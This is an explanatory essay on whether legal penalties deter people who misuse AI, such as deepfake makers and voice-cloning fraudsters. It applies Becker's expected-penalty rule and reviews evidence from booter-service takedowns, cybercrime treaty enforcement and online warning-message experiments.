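# Which kinds of AI misusers can penalties actually deter?

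## What makes a penalty deter anyone?

Deterrence is the prevention of an act through fear of its consequences. Criminologists have measured it in studies of robbery, unpaid fines and drunk driving, and governments now rely on it to prevent people from deliberately using artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm. Several countries have made it a crime to create or share sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated intimate images of real people, and fraud laws cover scammers who clone voices. Whether such penalties deter people who misuse AI depends heavily on what each person wants, knows about the law and can lose.

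A fifteen-year-old boy uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude. He does it on impulse, to impress his friends, and may not know it is a crime. He uses his own phone and half the school knows it was him, so a police officer could be at his parents' door the next day. An intelligence officer working abroad runs several hundred fake accounts and fills them with text from a language model. She knows the foreign law, but her government ordered the work, pays her for it and will not hand her over. If a legislature set five years in prison for both acts, the boy would probably be terrified if anyone told him. The officer would carry on even if the sentence were fifty years.

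Most misusers fall somewhere between these two. Five kinds are useful to compare: people who make sexual deepfakes, fraudsters, propagandists, states, and attackers driven by ideology. The kinds overlap (a state can employ propagandists, and some fraud rings also blackmail people with fake nudes), but their motives differ, so a threat that deters one may not deter another.

### The vocabulary

A penalty is any burden that a legal authority imposes for an act, such as a prison term, a fine or a civil judgment. Deterrence by punishment prevents an act through fear of a later penalty. Criminologists distinguish general deterrence, the effect of the threat on everyone who might offend, from specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the person who receives it. Specific deterrence has a poor record. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from his reviews of the research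 that prison either leaves reoffending unchanged or raises it a little, compared with probation and similar penalties.

Incapacitation means making it physically impossible for someone to offend, usually by locking them up, so it doesn't depend on fear of punishment. In *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (2017), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman accepts that incapacitation reduces theft and burglary outside prison but warns that it does much less against crimes of commerce such as drug dealing, where someone else takes the imprisoned person's place. The number of people in US prisons for drug crimes rose fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000, and by one estimate he cites, this raised the street price of cocaine by only 5 to 15 per cent. A fraud ring that loses a caller can presumably hire another too.

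Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it harder or less likely to succeed. Examples include a bank holding a suspicious transfer for a day and a company's image generator refusing to undress people. Criminologists call much the same thing situational crime prevention. A common worry is displacement, in which the offence shifts to another tool, place, victim or method. This worry is sometimes exaggerated. Nagin describes a review of nine evaluations of "hot spots" policing, in which police concentrate on the few street corners with the most crime. The reviewer found no material displacement to the surrounding blocks, some of which became safer. Switching apps takes less effort than moving to another neighbourhood, though, so this finding may not apply to software.

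Since Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham founded the study of deterrence in the eighteenth century, it has centred on three properties of a penalty: certainty, severity and speed. Certainty is how likely the offender thinks they are to be caught, severity is how heavy the penalty is once a court imposes it, and speed is how soon it follows the act. Beccaria thought a moderate penalty that was certain would make a stronger impression than a cruel one that offenders might escape, and most of the modern argument is about whether he was right.

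### Becker's rule

The standard formal account comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that a person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the person could get by putting the same time and resources into something else. He needed no special theory of the criminal mind, because he assumed that criminals have the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

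Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, write the choice out. Let p be the probability of getting caught and punished, and let U stand for how good or bad the person finds an outcome. The person commits the crime if

p × U(crime, punished) + (1 − p) × U(crime, unpunished) > U(no crime).

If the offender keeps the gain either way, and puts a money value on everything, this reduces to a rule short enough to use on any case: offend if

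G > p × F,

where G is the gain and F is what the penalty would cost the offender, in the offender's own estimation.

Suppose a fraudster expects to make $10,000 from a run of calls with a cloned voice. He thinks the chance of conviction is 1 in 200, and he would pay up to $200,000 to avoid the sentence. The expected cost is 200,000 ÷ 200, or $1,000, a tenth of the gain, so he makes the calls. In this calculation, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of conviction. Either raises the expected cost to $2,000, which is still too little to deter him. To stop him, the state would have to raise the chance of conviction above 1 in 20 or impose a penalty he would pay more than $2 million to avoid.

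The same rule gives a different answer for the boy with the app. If the prank is worth $50 to him, then even at a 1 in 200 chance of punishment, any penalty he considers worse than losing $10,000 should deter him. A criminal record would surely qualify. The smaller the gain, the lower the chance of punishment needed to deter someone. For the officer abroad, that chance is close to zero, so the expected penalty is also close to zero, however severe the punishment.

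Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, split the probability p into the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest, then multiply both by the average sentence. With an arrest rate of 40 per cent, a conviction rate of 50 per cent and a ten-year sentence, a criminal can expect 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 years in prison. Their estimates from 1970 data on 31 or 32 US states, depending on the crime, are much lower, averaging 1.82 months for a robbery, about six days for a burglary and about three days for a larceny (ordinary theft). An online offence adds more steps. If one victim in five reports a scam, police identify the scammer in one reported case in ten and a court convicts one identified scammer in four, then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 gives the fraudster's 1 in 200 chance of conviction.

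Taken literally, the rule implies that a small chance of a very long sentence deters better than a large chance of a short one, if the expected sentence is the same and each added year hurts more than the year before, as Durlauf and Nagin suppose. It also saves money on police. This is the basis of Becker's conclusion that governments should catch few offenders and punish them heavily. But Becker remarked that people with judicial experience believed a change in the probability of punishment mattered more than a change in the punishment itself, and that none of the prominent theories helped explain why.

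### Why certainty outweighs severity

Longer sentences deter less than their length suggests, partly because people discount the future. A year in prison that starts a decade from now feels lighter than a year that starts on Monday. Suppose an offender discounts at 10 per cent a year, so that each later year weighs about a tenth less than the one before it. A ten-year sentence then feels like 6.1 years, and a twenty-year sentence feels like 8.5. Doubling the term therefore adds about 39 per cent to the expected punishment as the offender feels it, whereas doubling the chance of conviction would add 100 per cent. For a more impatient person, perhaps a teenager or someone in debt, who counts each year at three quarters of the previous one, the second decade adds less than 6 per cent.

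Delay before the sentence has a similar effect. At the same 10 per cent annual discount rate, a penalty that arrives three years after the act counts for a quarter less. Nagin is cautious about this effect, because someone facing prison may rationally want to get it over with, and because researchers have found the speed of punishment hard to measure.

Discounting also helps explain why a criminal might care whether he faces a 1-in-100 chance of one year in prison or a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten, a puzzle posed by the economist Gordon Tullock, which appears in *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*. The expected sentence is about three and a half days either way, but at a 10 per cent discount rate the ten-year threat carries only about two thirds as much weight as the one-year threat. Attitudes to risk are another reason. In Becker's model, people who enjoy a gamble respond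 more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, while people who dislike gambles respond more to severity.

Another reason harsher penalties do little to deter crime is that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, according to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice. A legislature can raise a maximum sentence from five years to ten without any potential offender hearing of it. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2025), the social psychologist Tom Tyler makes the more general point that people respond to how likely they think punishment is, and the actual likelihood matters only insofar as it shapes that perception.

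Misjudging the risk of being caught can make people easier to deter. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of the economics literature, reports an argument by Durlauf and Nagin that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so where the perceived chance of detection is very low, even a small rise in it may change behaviour a good deal. That would explain why advertising a crackdown can work, an approach police have also tried on customers of online attack services.

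A new penalty's deterrent effect may not last. Roodman describes the British Road Safety Act of 1967, which made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08 per cent alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell noticeably when the law came into force, but most of the gain had gone within a few years. H. Laurence Ross, who studied the episode, thought that publicity had led drivers to overestimate their risk, and that they then learned it was lower. In 1970 British police gave one breath test for every two million vehicle miles. Finland instead lengthened its sentences, doubling the maximum for drunk driving to four years in 1950 and raising it to eight for fatal accidents in 1957. Ross saw no obvious drop in accidents or deaths after either change. A new AI offence may well follow the British pattern, scaring people when the law passes but deterring them less as they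 gradually learn how few cases reach court.

Arrest also has consequences beyond the legal penalty. Friends and family find out, and the person can lose a job or a university offer. Nagin suggests that these informal consequences may far outweigh the formal penalty, and that they follow from the arrest itself, whatever the sentence. They are most severe for people with good reputations. Repeat offenders, as Mapping Ignorance notes, have already suffered them.

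The direct evidence on certainty comes mostly from policing. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply. In Washington, DC, terror alerts between 2002 and 2003 put extra officers on the streets around the Mall, about 50 per cent more by anecdotal accounts, and crime there fell during the alerts. In Minneapolis, the researchers Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly chose crime hot spots to receive roughly double the usual patrols, and total crime calls from those spots dropped by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin, who assembles these cases, uses them to correct Beccaria, arguing that what deters is "the certainty of apprehension, not the severity of the ensuing consequences". Certainty of punishment depends on arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentencing, and almost all the evidence concerns arrest. The National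 Institute of Justice adds that nobody has shown deterrence to rise with the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment. This evidence gives much less support to a law that makes prison mandatory for AI fraud than to a unit that finds the fraudsters.

Two cautions apply when extending this to AI. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", by being present where it would otherwise happen. He knows of little strong evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others, and he doubts that better investigations raise the risk of arrest much. In occupied Denmark, fraud rose less than robbery when the police vanished, presumably because patrols had not been watching for it. Most AI misuse resembles fraud in this respect. A street patrol does not deter someone misusing AI on a laptop, and the closest thing to a sentinel is whoever runs the service they are using.

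Another reason for caution is Hawaii's HOPE programme, which punished every probation violation quickly and predictably. Early evaluations were very encouraging, but five later trials on the US mainland mostly failed to repeat the result. In the four-state trial that Roodman tabulates, 40 per cent of the HOPE group faced a new arrest, against 44 per cent of people on ordinary probation, a difference that could be due to chance. He concludes that swift and certain penalties can shape behaviour where violations are easy to detect, but may not change it much even then, because many offenders have few other options. A lack of options is probably more of a factor for a worker in a scam call centre than for a schoolboy.

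### The case for severity

No deterrence researcher thinks severity is irrelevant, and some think the field has come to undervalue it. Mendes and McDonald point out that Becker's rule multiplies certainty by severity, so a penalty of zero gives an expected punishment of zero however many offenders the police catch. Yet many statisticians have tested a different theory, in which certainty and severity are separate terms that add up. Mendes and McDonald reviewed 39 analyses in 33 published studies. Of the 15 that used an additive model, 13 found no effect of severity. Of the 24 that used a multiplicative model, 15 found an effect. They then applied a multiplicative model to data in which earlier authors had found no effect of severity, and found that longer sentences were associated with less robbery and burglary. For larceny, the result depended on how they built the model.

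The logic is sound, but the statistical evidence is weaker. Comparing states at a single point in time cannot easily show whether heavy sentences reduce crime or high crime changes sentences, and it confuses deterrence with the crime prevented by keeping offenders in prison. Nagin and Durlauf consider these flaws serious enough to discount that whole generation of research, including the parts that favour certainty. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* argues that the greater weight researchers attach to certainty could be an artefact of how they specify their models. On this evidence alone, the question would be open.

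Better evidence comes from a pardon in Italy. In July 2006 the Italian parliament responded to prison overcrowding by cutting up to three years from most inmates' sentences, and almost 22,000 people were released on 1 August. Anyone who offended again within five years would serve the suspended remainder, between one and 36 months, on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face quite different threats depending only on when they had entered prison, which is close to random. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) followed the released prisoners for seven months and found that each extra month of suspended sentence cut the probability of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points, or about 1.3 per cent. The paper's estimated elasticity is −0.74, so a 50 per cent longer expected sentence would lower reoffending by about 35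 per cent. Young people responded much as adults did, but people with relatively long original sentences did not seem to respond at all.

Roodman notes that the prisoners threatened with the most months had also served the least time, so if prison itself makes people more likely to reoffend, their shorter stays could explain some or all of the difference. His best guess is still that deterrence explains much of it. He adds that the threat was unusually vivid because each person knew how many months he personally faced.

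California's threat was the opposite kind, long and general. Its "three strikes" law of 1994 set 25 years to life for a further felony after two serious or violent ones. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two strikes against people who had also been tried twice for strikeable offences but were convicted of a lesser offence one of those times. By Roodman's reading of the main result, the people with two strikes had about 15 per cent fewer arrests a year. Helland and Tabarrok found no such difference in Illinois and New York, which had no three-strikes law, as one would expect if the law caused the difference in California. Nagin counts the study among the five convincing ones on prison as a deterrent. But the effect was small for such a large increase in punishment. The law roughly quadrupled the sentence, which makes the elasticity about −0.12, a sixth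 of the Italian figure.

The effect may be smaller still. Roodman obtained the data and found that the two-strikers had fewer earlier arrests than the comparison group, an average of 7.57 against 8.53, so they may have been somewhat less criminal to start with. He also found that the effect was almost entirely in drug crimes, where arrests were 31 per cent lower. For major violent and property crimes the difference was a negligible 0.3 per cent. Laws of this type may also do harm. *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws* (Marvell and Moody, 2001) associates them with 10 to 12 per cent more homicides in the short run, and suggests that a few criminals who feared the longer sentence killed victims and witnesses to avoid identification. This is an example of backlash, a rise in offending provoked by a penalty. An AI misuser facing a longer sentence likewise has more reason to put effort into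 hiding.

Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed two decades of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to the availability of decent legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of penalties. Roodman puts the deterrent effect of longer sentences in the United States near zero.

These findings are consistent if the effect of a longer sentence depends on how long the sentence already is. Nagin argues that the first months of prison deter crime, while adding a twentieth year to a nineteen-year sentence deters almost no additional crime. His best illustration is an experiment on people who had not paid court-ordered fines. Many paid when they faced the imminent prospect of even a short spell in jail, an effect the experimenters called "the miracle of the cells". The Italian threat was also short and definite,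 about 14 months on average. So Mendes and McDonald are right that some real consequence has to follow an arrest, and Roodman may also be right that American sentences are long past the point where lengthening them helps. Until recently, many kinds of AI misuse carried no specific penalty, so creating a modest one could have more effect than the American research on long sentences suggests, provided that somebody enforces it.

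### Four tests

Becker's rule, corrected for what people know and how they feel about time, comes down to questions that one can ask about any misuser:

- Does the person know of the penalty?
- Does the person expect to be identified?
- Does the person live within reach of the court?
- Does the person have something to lose that outweighs the aim?

Knowledge is the easiest condition to meet, and even an inaccurate belief can deter people, as it did British drivers for a year or two. But knowledge alone does not guarantee deterrence. In a survey of young American men, those who reached the age at which adult courts would try them raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points on average. The economist Randi Hjalmarsson analysed the answers and found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

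The probability of punishment, p, depends on both identifying offenders and being able to reach them, and these fail for different reasons. Investigators may never learn who sent a message, or they may know the sender's name, rank and office address but have no way to bring the person before a judge. Either failure reduces the expected penalty to nearly nothing, and a more severe punishment does not restore it.

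Offenders risk informal losses, such as a job or a reputation, as well as years of liberty. In Becker's model, a person weighs these losses against the value of their aim, which is the hardest part to quantify. It is much harder to put a value on a cause that someone is willing to die for than on a fraudster's $10,000, and if the person values the aim highly enough, no lawful penalty will outweigh it.

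The penalty may fail to deter the boy with the app only because he doesn't know about it. He is easy to find, is within the court's jurisdiction, and is risking nearly everything for a joke, so a frank half-hour talk at school could do more to deter him than adding five years to the sentence. The intelligence officer knows the law and may assume that foreign investigators will eventually publish her name, but she can escape punishment by staying out of countries that would arrest her.

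## Have penalties and warnings reduced crime online?

Most evidence on deterrence comes from crimes that a passing police officer could see. Among online crimes, researchers have the best figures for denial-of-service attacks for hire, in which a customer pays a website to flood someone's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. The operators of these sites call them "stressers", but nearly everyone else calls them booters. Most customers want to knock an opponent out of an online game, though teenagers have also used booters to disrupt exams at their schools.

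Booters are a close parallel to cheap AI tools such as the apps that make fake nudes. Customers need no technical skill. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and $10 to $20 buys enough to cut off an ordinary home connection. Most customers are young and lose interest after a few attacks. Buying an attack is a crime in most countries, but many customers have believed that booters are legal, an idea operators encourage by describing their sites as tools for testing how much traffic a server can handle. However, booter customers depend on a website that police can seize, while someone running an AI model on a home computer does not.

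### Counting the attacks

Researchers can count these attacks without waiting for victims to report them. Many booters bounce traffic off other people's badly configured computers. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs decoys that appear to have this weakness but don't pass the traffic on. When a booter tries to use a decoy, the centre learns the victim's address. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analysed five years of these records and checked them against the running totals that booters display on their sites to attract customers.

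Attack numbers were growing and tend to rise in school holidays, so simply comparing the weeks before and after a police operation would be misleading. The team instead modelled how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, and looked for periods when the real number dropped well below that. They found five, each close to a police action or court case.

| Event | Fall below the expected number | Duration |
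|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

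This procedure is likely to give the police too much credit. The team started from the falls, looked for events that might explain them, and fitted the length of each period to the fall. Their timeline has 13 events in those 34 months, about one every eleven weeks, so a fall with an unrelated cause could easily have an event nearby. Collier and colleagues accept that factors unknown to them may have caused the falls.

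Differences between countries are some evidence that the effects are real. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland but not in Russia, which is unlikely to extradite anyone. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, a backlash presumably meant as revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation. A separate team, using traffic data from internet providers, also found a fall after the FBI's action in December 2018, though a smaller one.

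### Court cases and arrests

Two of the five falls in attacks, including the largest in the table, followed a sentencing. Yet the 2019 study concludes that publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*. They count four sentencing episodes in the period, and attacks did not fall significantly after two of them.

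Harsher sentences were not followed by larger falls in attacks. The vDOS defendant, who was 19, received a suspended sentence. The Mirai author got six months' home confinement, 2,500 hours of community service and an order to repay $8.6 million. In April 2017, a British court gave the teenager who ran a booter called Titaniumstresser two years in custody, and no significant fall followed.

The falls also varied oddly between countries. After the vDOS sentencing in Britain, attacks fell by 37 per cent on Russian targets, 30 per cent on French targets and only 20 per cent on British targets, while attacks on American targets hardly changed. For one of the two cases, the booters' own totals show no fall. Collier and colleagues also searched about 1.8 million messages from chat channels used by booter customers and operators, and found no discussion of the sentencings. They suspect that something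 else was disrupting the market, such as large booters going offline for their own reasons.

Another possible explanation is that news reports of a trial nearly always mention that the attacks are illegal, so a newcomer searching for a booter may come across a report and reconsider. If so, the publicity would deter newcomers regardless of the length of the sentence.

Arrests did little better. The team identified 45 arrests in five campaigns, and the three campaigns that produced 38 of them made no measurable difference. Chat messages and interviews with nine booter operators suggest that this was because operators and customers put the chance of punishment, in the terms of Becker's rule, near zero. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt safe from arrest, while small operators and customers thought the police had better things to do. "The FBI has no control over France," one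 user wrote. Operators also tended to assume that anyone who got caught had made a mistake they would avoid.

Publicity can even help an illegal market. Collier and colleagues cite Isak Ladegaard's work on dark web drug markets, where revenue seems to have risen after high-profile sentences.

### A treaty against cybercrime

If operators feel safe because they are abroad, closer cooperation between countries should worry them. The main attempt at this is the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which includes provisions for preserving stored computer data and sharing it with investigators in other member countries. A 2017 study by Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang, summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested the treaty's effect. It used records of denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Twenty-three of the countries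 had joined the treaty, 12 of them with reservations, which are opt-outs from particular provisions.

Enforcing the treaty cut attacks on a country by at least 11.8 per cent, and by as much as 68.7 per cent where the country had made no reservations. Countries with reservations about cooperation saw no decline. Attackers may well have known which countries' police would help a foreign investigator, though it seems unlikely they had read the treaty. This is some of the best evidence that the ability to enforce the law across borders matters, separately from the penalty the law sets.

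The evidence that the cybercrime treaty reduced crime overall is weaker. Attacks rose in countries outside the treaty, which Hui and his co-authors attribute to displacement, with attackers choosing victims in places where an investigation was less likely to reach them. They think that while only some countries enforce the treaty, its total effect is "ambiguous at best". Countries that enforce the treaty in full may also be the ones that improve their network defences, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was.

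### Taking the sites down

Police can sometimes close a site without reaching the person who runs it. In the simplest example in the booter records, an FBI agent phoned the owner of HackForums, a popular forum for amateur hackers, in October 2016. The owner then closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks stayed below the expected level for 13 weeks. No other central meeting place replaced it, and booters moved to small, scattered chat channels.

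The FBI went further in December 2018, with three arrests and the seizure of 15 web addresses, and attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. One former server manager told Collier and colleagues that he quit after the FBI's action because the work was dull and he no longer thought it worth the risk. That may be why the people who maintain booters are easier to scare off than the profits of the biggest sites would suggest.

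Four years later, on 14 December 2022, police in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands began a much larger operation, seizing 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of all those then working. They arrested six people in the United States and an 18-year-old in Britain, and in May 2023 they seized 13 more addresses. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of the team had helped the police by testing and ranking booters beforehand, so they had unusually good data but were evaluating an operation they had taken part in.

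The first wave of takedowns cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent. All four sets of attack records show a significant fall, though one shows it only for the type of attack that booters mostly use. The second wave had no detectable effect. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, typically in less than two days. Visits to the revived sites were 80 to 90 per cent lower than visits to the originals had been, but attack numbers still recovered within about six weeks, so customers had presumably found newer booters or other methods.

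A 30 per cent fall that lasts six weeks prevents about 3.5 per cent of a year's attacks. The takedown may have prevented fewer, because attacks often dip around Christmas. The previous Christmas, when there was no takedown, attacks fell significantly in two of the four sets of records. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the fall they measured as an upper limit on what the police achieved.

It is also unclear how much of the fall was due to deterrence by punishment. Many customers probably stopped because they couldn't find a working site, which is denial, not punishment. Some plainly weren't frightened, since automated accounts kept sending orders to the seized booters for months, apparently without anyone noticing the sites were gone.

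Some operators and users showed signs of fear, however. Twenty-three of the first 48 booters never returned, and some operators' messages suggest they meant to leave the market. One described the income as risky and unsustainable. In posts on HackForums, users who had once mocked the competence of the British police now dwelt on the chance of arrest, and they claimed much less often that booters are legal. These posts are few, and their writers may not be typical.

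Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried to change those perceptions directly. Before the first wave, it set up fake booters that let visitors register and then showed them a warning about the law. The sites drew 7,001 visits in two months, most of them in a short burst, and had very few after about a week. The NCA also visited a few people who had registered. Its larger aim was to make customers wonder whether the next booter they tried was run by the police.

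*Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post on the results, suggests a modest standard for success, in which booters stop being casual tools for teenagers and gamers and become a niche service for committed criminals. Many booter users seem to have been people who could be deterred, since fewer than 3 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

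### Telling customers the law

The cheapest police action in the booter records was an advertising campaign that cost a few thousand pounds. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain aged 16 to 24 searched for booters. The adverts, which psychologists helped to design, warned that the attacks were illegal.

Attacks had been growing in both countries during 2017, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope steepened to 6.8 and the British slope flattened to −0.1. Attacks on British addresses are a fair guide to the attacks British customers buy, because online games usually match players with others in their own country.

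The number of attacks stopped growing but didn't fall. Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts kept newcomers out but had little effect on established customers, who already knew where to go and didn't need to search. Growth resumed a few months after the campaign ended. Such warnings would have to continue for as long as new teenagers keep discovering booters.

This is only one campaign in one country, and it began within days of the vDOS sentencing in Britain, so news of that case could have contributed to the early effect. When police elsewhere in Europe copied the adverts, the short-term results were mixed, according to Vu and colleagues.

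Collier and his co-authors don't regard the British result as classical deterrence. They think the adverts undermined a shared belief that booting is harmless and more or less legal, and did not change anyone's calculation of risk. But these two effects overlap, because someone who believes an act is legal expects no penalty, and learning otherwise raises the penalty they expect. The adverts also show them that the police are paying attention. An NCA officer compared the adverts to a police car driving past just as a burglar sets out on his first job, which is very close to Nagin's idea of the police as sentinels. A former booter operator who had quit after an email from American law enforcement thought messages would work better than arrests, because a young person would see a message as a second chance.

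### Warnings at the moment of the act

The adverts reached people while they were looking for a booter. Researchers have tested the same approach more rigorously on people looking for sexual images, by building fake websites and recording whether visitors continued after a warning.

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, from the Australian Institute of Criminology, describes the experiment nearest to sexual deepfakes. It used a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The researchers randomly divided 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to enter the site into three groups. One group went straight to the front page, and 60 per cent of them tried to go further. A second group first saw a text warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and 43 per cent tried to go further. A third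 group saw the same warning with an animation, and 38 per cent tried to go further.

The plain warning turned away more than a quarter of the men who would otherwise have continued, and the animated one more than a third. Still, roughly four in ten of the men who saw a warning ignored it. The warning did not say that anyone would be caught, and it mentioned only images of minors, although the site asked for images of women. A person about to upload a classmate's photograph to a "nudify" app is in much the same position, deciding in seconds and perhaps without knowing the law.

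Warnings may work without a threat. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trial with 474 men aged 18 to 30 and a fake site that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. The researchers used this as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material (sexual images and videos of children), which they could not offer. Three quarters of the men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 35 to 47 per cent of those who saw one. The deterrent message raised the odds of staying out about fivefold, and the two therapeutic messages raised them three- to fourfold.

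Prichard and colleagues did not show any group a neutral message, so their trial cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the interruption. Perhaps any notice that interrupts people and hints that someone is watching would be enough. The men were also trying to reach something that claimed to be legal, and people set on committing a serious crime may be harder to deter.

*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examines warnings on Pornhub in Britain. In February 2021 the site began to show a warning when a search suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material, and in March 2022 it added a chatbot that directed people to a confidential helpline. The proportion of searches that triggered the warning fell over the following year and a half. In one year of the study, 2.2 million browsing sessions received a warning. About 82 per cent of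 them received only one, and most of those users went on to watch legal videos on the site.

The 82 per cent figure is only weak evidence that the warnings worked. Many of those people might have searched only once without a warning, and there are no figures from before the first warning to compare with. The figure also counts sessions rather than people, so someone who came back with a fresh browser would be counted twice.

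The operator switched the chatbot off for about four weeks in July 2023, which allowed a rough test of its effect. The share of searches that triggered the warning was 0.101 per cent in July 2021, when there was only the warning, 0.080 per cent in July 2022, when there was also the chatbot, and 0.088 per cent in July 2023, with the chatbot off. The rise in 2023 suggests that the chatbot had helped a little. But the 2023 figure was still well below the one for 2021, when there was also no chatbot, so something else was reducing these searches too. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times but led to only 1,656 requests for information and roughly 68 calls or chats with the helpline.

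In February 2025, Google changed its long-standing warning to people who search for child sexual abuse material. The old version mostly told people how to report illegal material, while the new one put more weight on the consequences of searching and where to find confidential help. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, found that the change reduced further such searches in the same session by 3.8 percentage points. On average, 0.73 per cent of people clicked through to a source of help. Several of the researchers work for Google, which also supplied the data. Because people saw a warning both before and after the change, the study measures the new message's effect relative to the old one, not relative to no warning.

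Legal threats should be weakest on Tor, where offenders have the most reason to feel safe. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Ahmia, a Tor search engine that blocks searches for child sexual abuse material and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. Over 140 days in 2025, more than 3 million searches triggered the warning. For the second 70 days, the researchers replaced the old page with eight new messages and a neutral one. Two of the new messages stressed arrest and other personal consequences, and two stressed the harm to children. The other four stressed either how easy it is to get help or the searcher's own distress.

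The share of warnings that led to a click on a source of help rose from 8.73 per cent before the change to 15.67 per cent after it. The page also had a new, simpler layout, which probably accounts for about half of the rise, because even the neutral message drew clicks 12.17 per cent of the time on days when the site assigned messages at random. On those days the most effective message was one about harm to children, which raised the odds of a click by 76 per cent compared with the neutral message. The legal threats drew clicks more often than the neutral message but less often than the harm messages. The differences between the eight messages were modest.

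These results measure whether people sought help, not whether the warnings prevented offences. Ó Ciardha and colleagues found no detectable fall in the share of searches that triggered a warning, whichever message people saw. They suggest that earlier measures may already have discouraged the people easiest to discourage, since such searches on Ahmia had fallen by 57.7 per cent between 2017 and 2024. Ahmia does not track individuals, so nobody can tell whether the people who clicked on the help page stopped looking for abuse images, or whether those who ignored it found them somewhere else.

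## How likely is an AI misuser to be identified?

The voice-cloning fraudster's 1 in 200 chance of conviction is the chance that a victim reports the scam, police identify the scammer and a court convicts him. AI mostly affects identification, which has several parts. Someone may first have to realise that a voice, picture or post is artificial. Investigators then look for the account or model that produced it and the person behind the account. The case can fail at any of these points.

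The chances below are invented, to show how the arithmetic works. Each one assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Invented chance | Overall chance of conviction if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| The victim notices and reports the harm | 1 in 5 | 1 in 36 |
| Someone recognises the content as generated | 1 in 2 | 1 in 90 |
| Investigators find the account or model behind it | 1 in 3 | 1 in 60 |
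| They tie the account to a person | 1 in 3 | 1 in 60 |
| The person is within reach of a court, which convicts | 1 in 2 | 1 in 90 |

The overall chance is 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 180. Doubling the chance at any one step would double the overall chance, but reporting has the most room to improve. If every victim went to the police, the overall chance would rise fivefold without any new technology, whereas a perfect detector of AI content would only double it. If attribution, the two steps that lead from the content to a person, never failed, the overall chance would be 1 in 20, which is the voice-cloning fraudster's break-even point.

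Identifying a misuser doesn't always require every step. A woman who has sent money to a cloned voice can report the theft without knowing that the voice was synthetic, and the police can follow the money instead of the software. Extra trails also help. If the AI account and the bank transfer each give investigators an independent 1 in 9 chance of reaching the culprit, the chance that at least one works is about 21 per cent, which raises the overall chance to about 1 in 95.

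An average also hides large differences between people. Better attribution, for example, wouldn't make an intelligence officer any more likely to face court. Repeat offending raises the risk of conviction. If the chance is 1 in 180 per offence and each offence carries an independent risk, someone who commits 125 offences has about an even chance of being convicted at least once. The risks usually aren't independent, though, because a method of hiding that worked once will probably work again.

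### Arrest rates on record

The best-known empirical estimate dates from 2018, when Third Way, a US think tank, estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of the cyber incidents in the United States each year lead to an arrest. Peters and Jordan explain in *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap* that Third Way divided the annual arrests for computer crime by the number of incidents reported to the FBI. Peters, who worked at Third Way, and Jordan concede that the data are imperfect and combine many kinds of activity.

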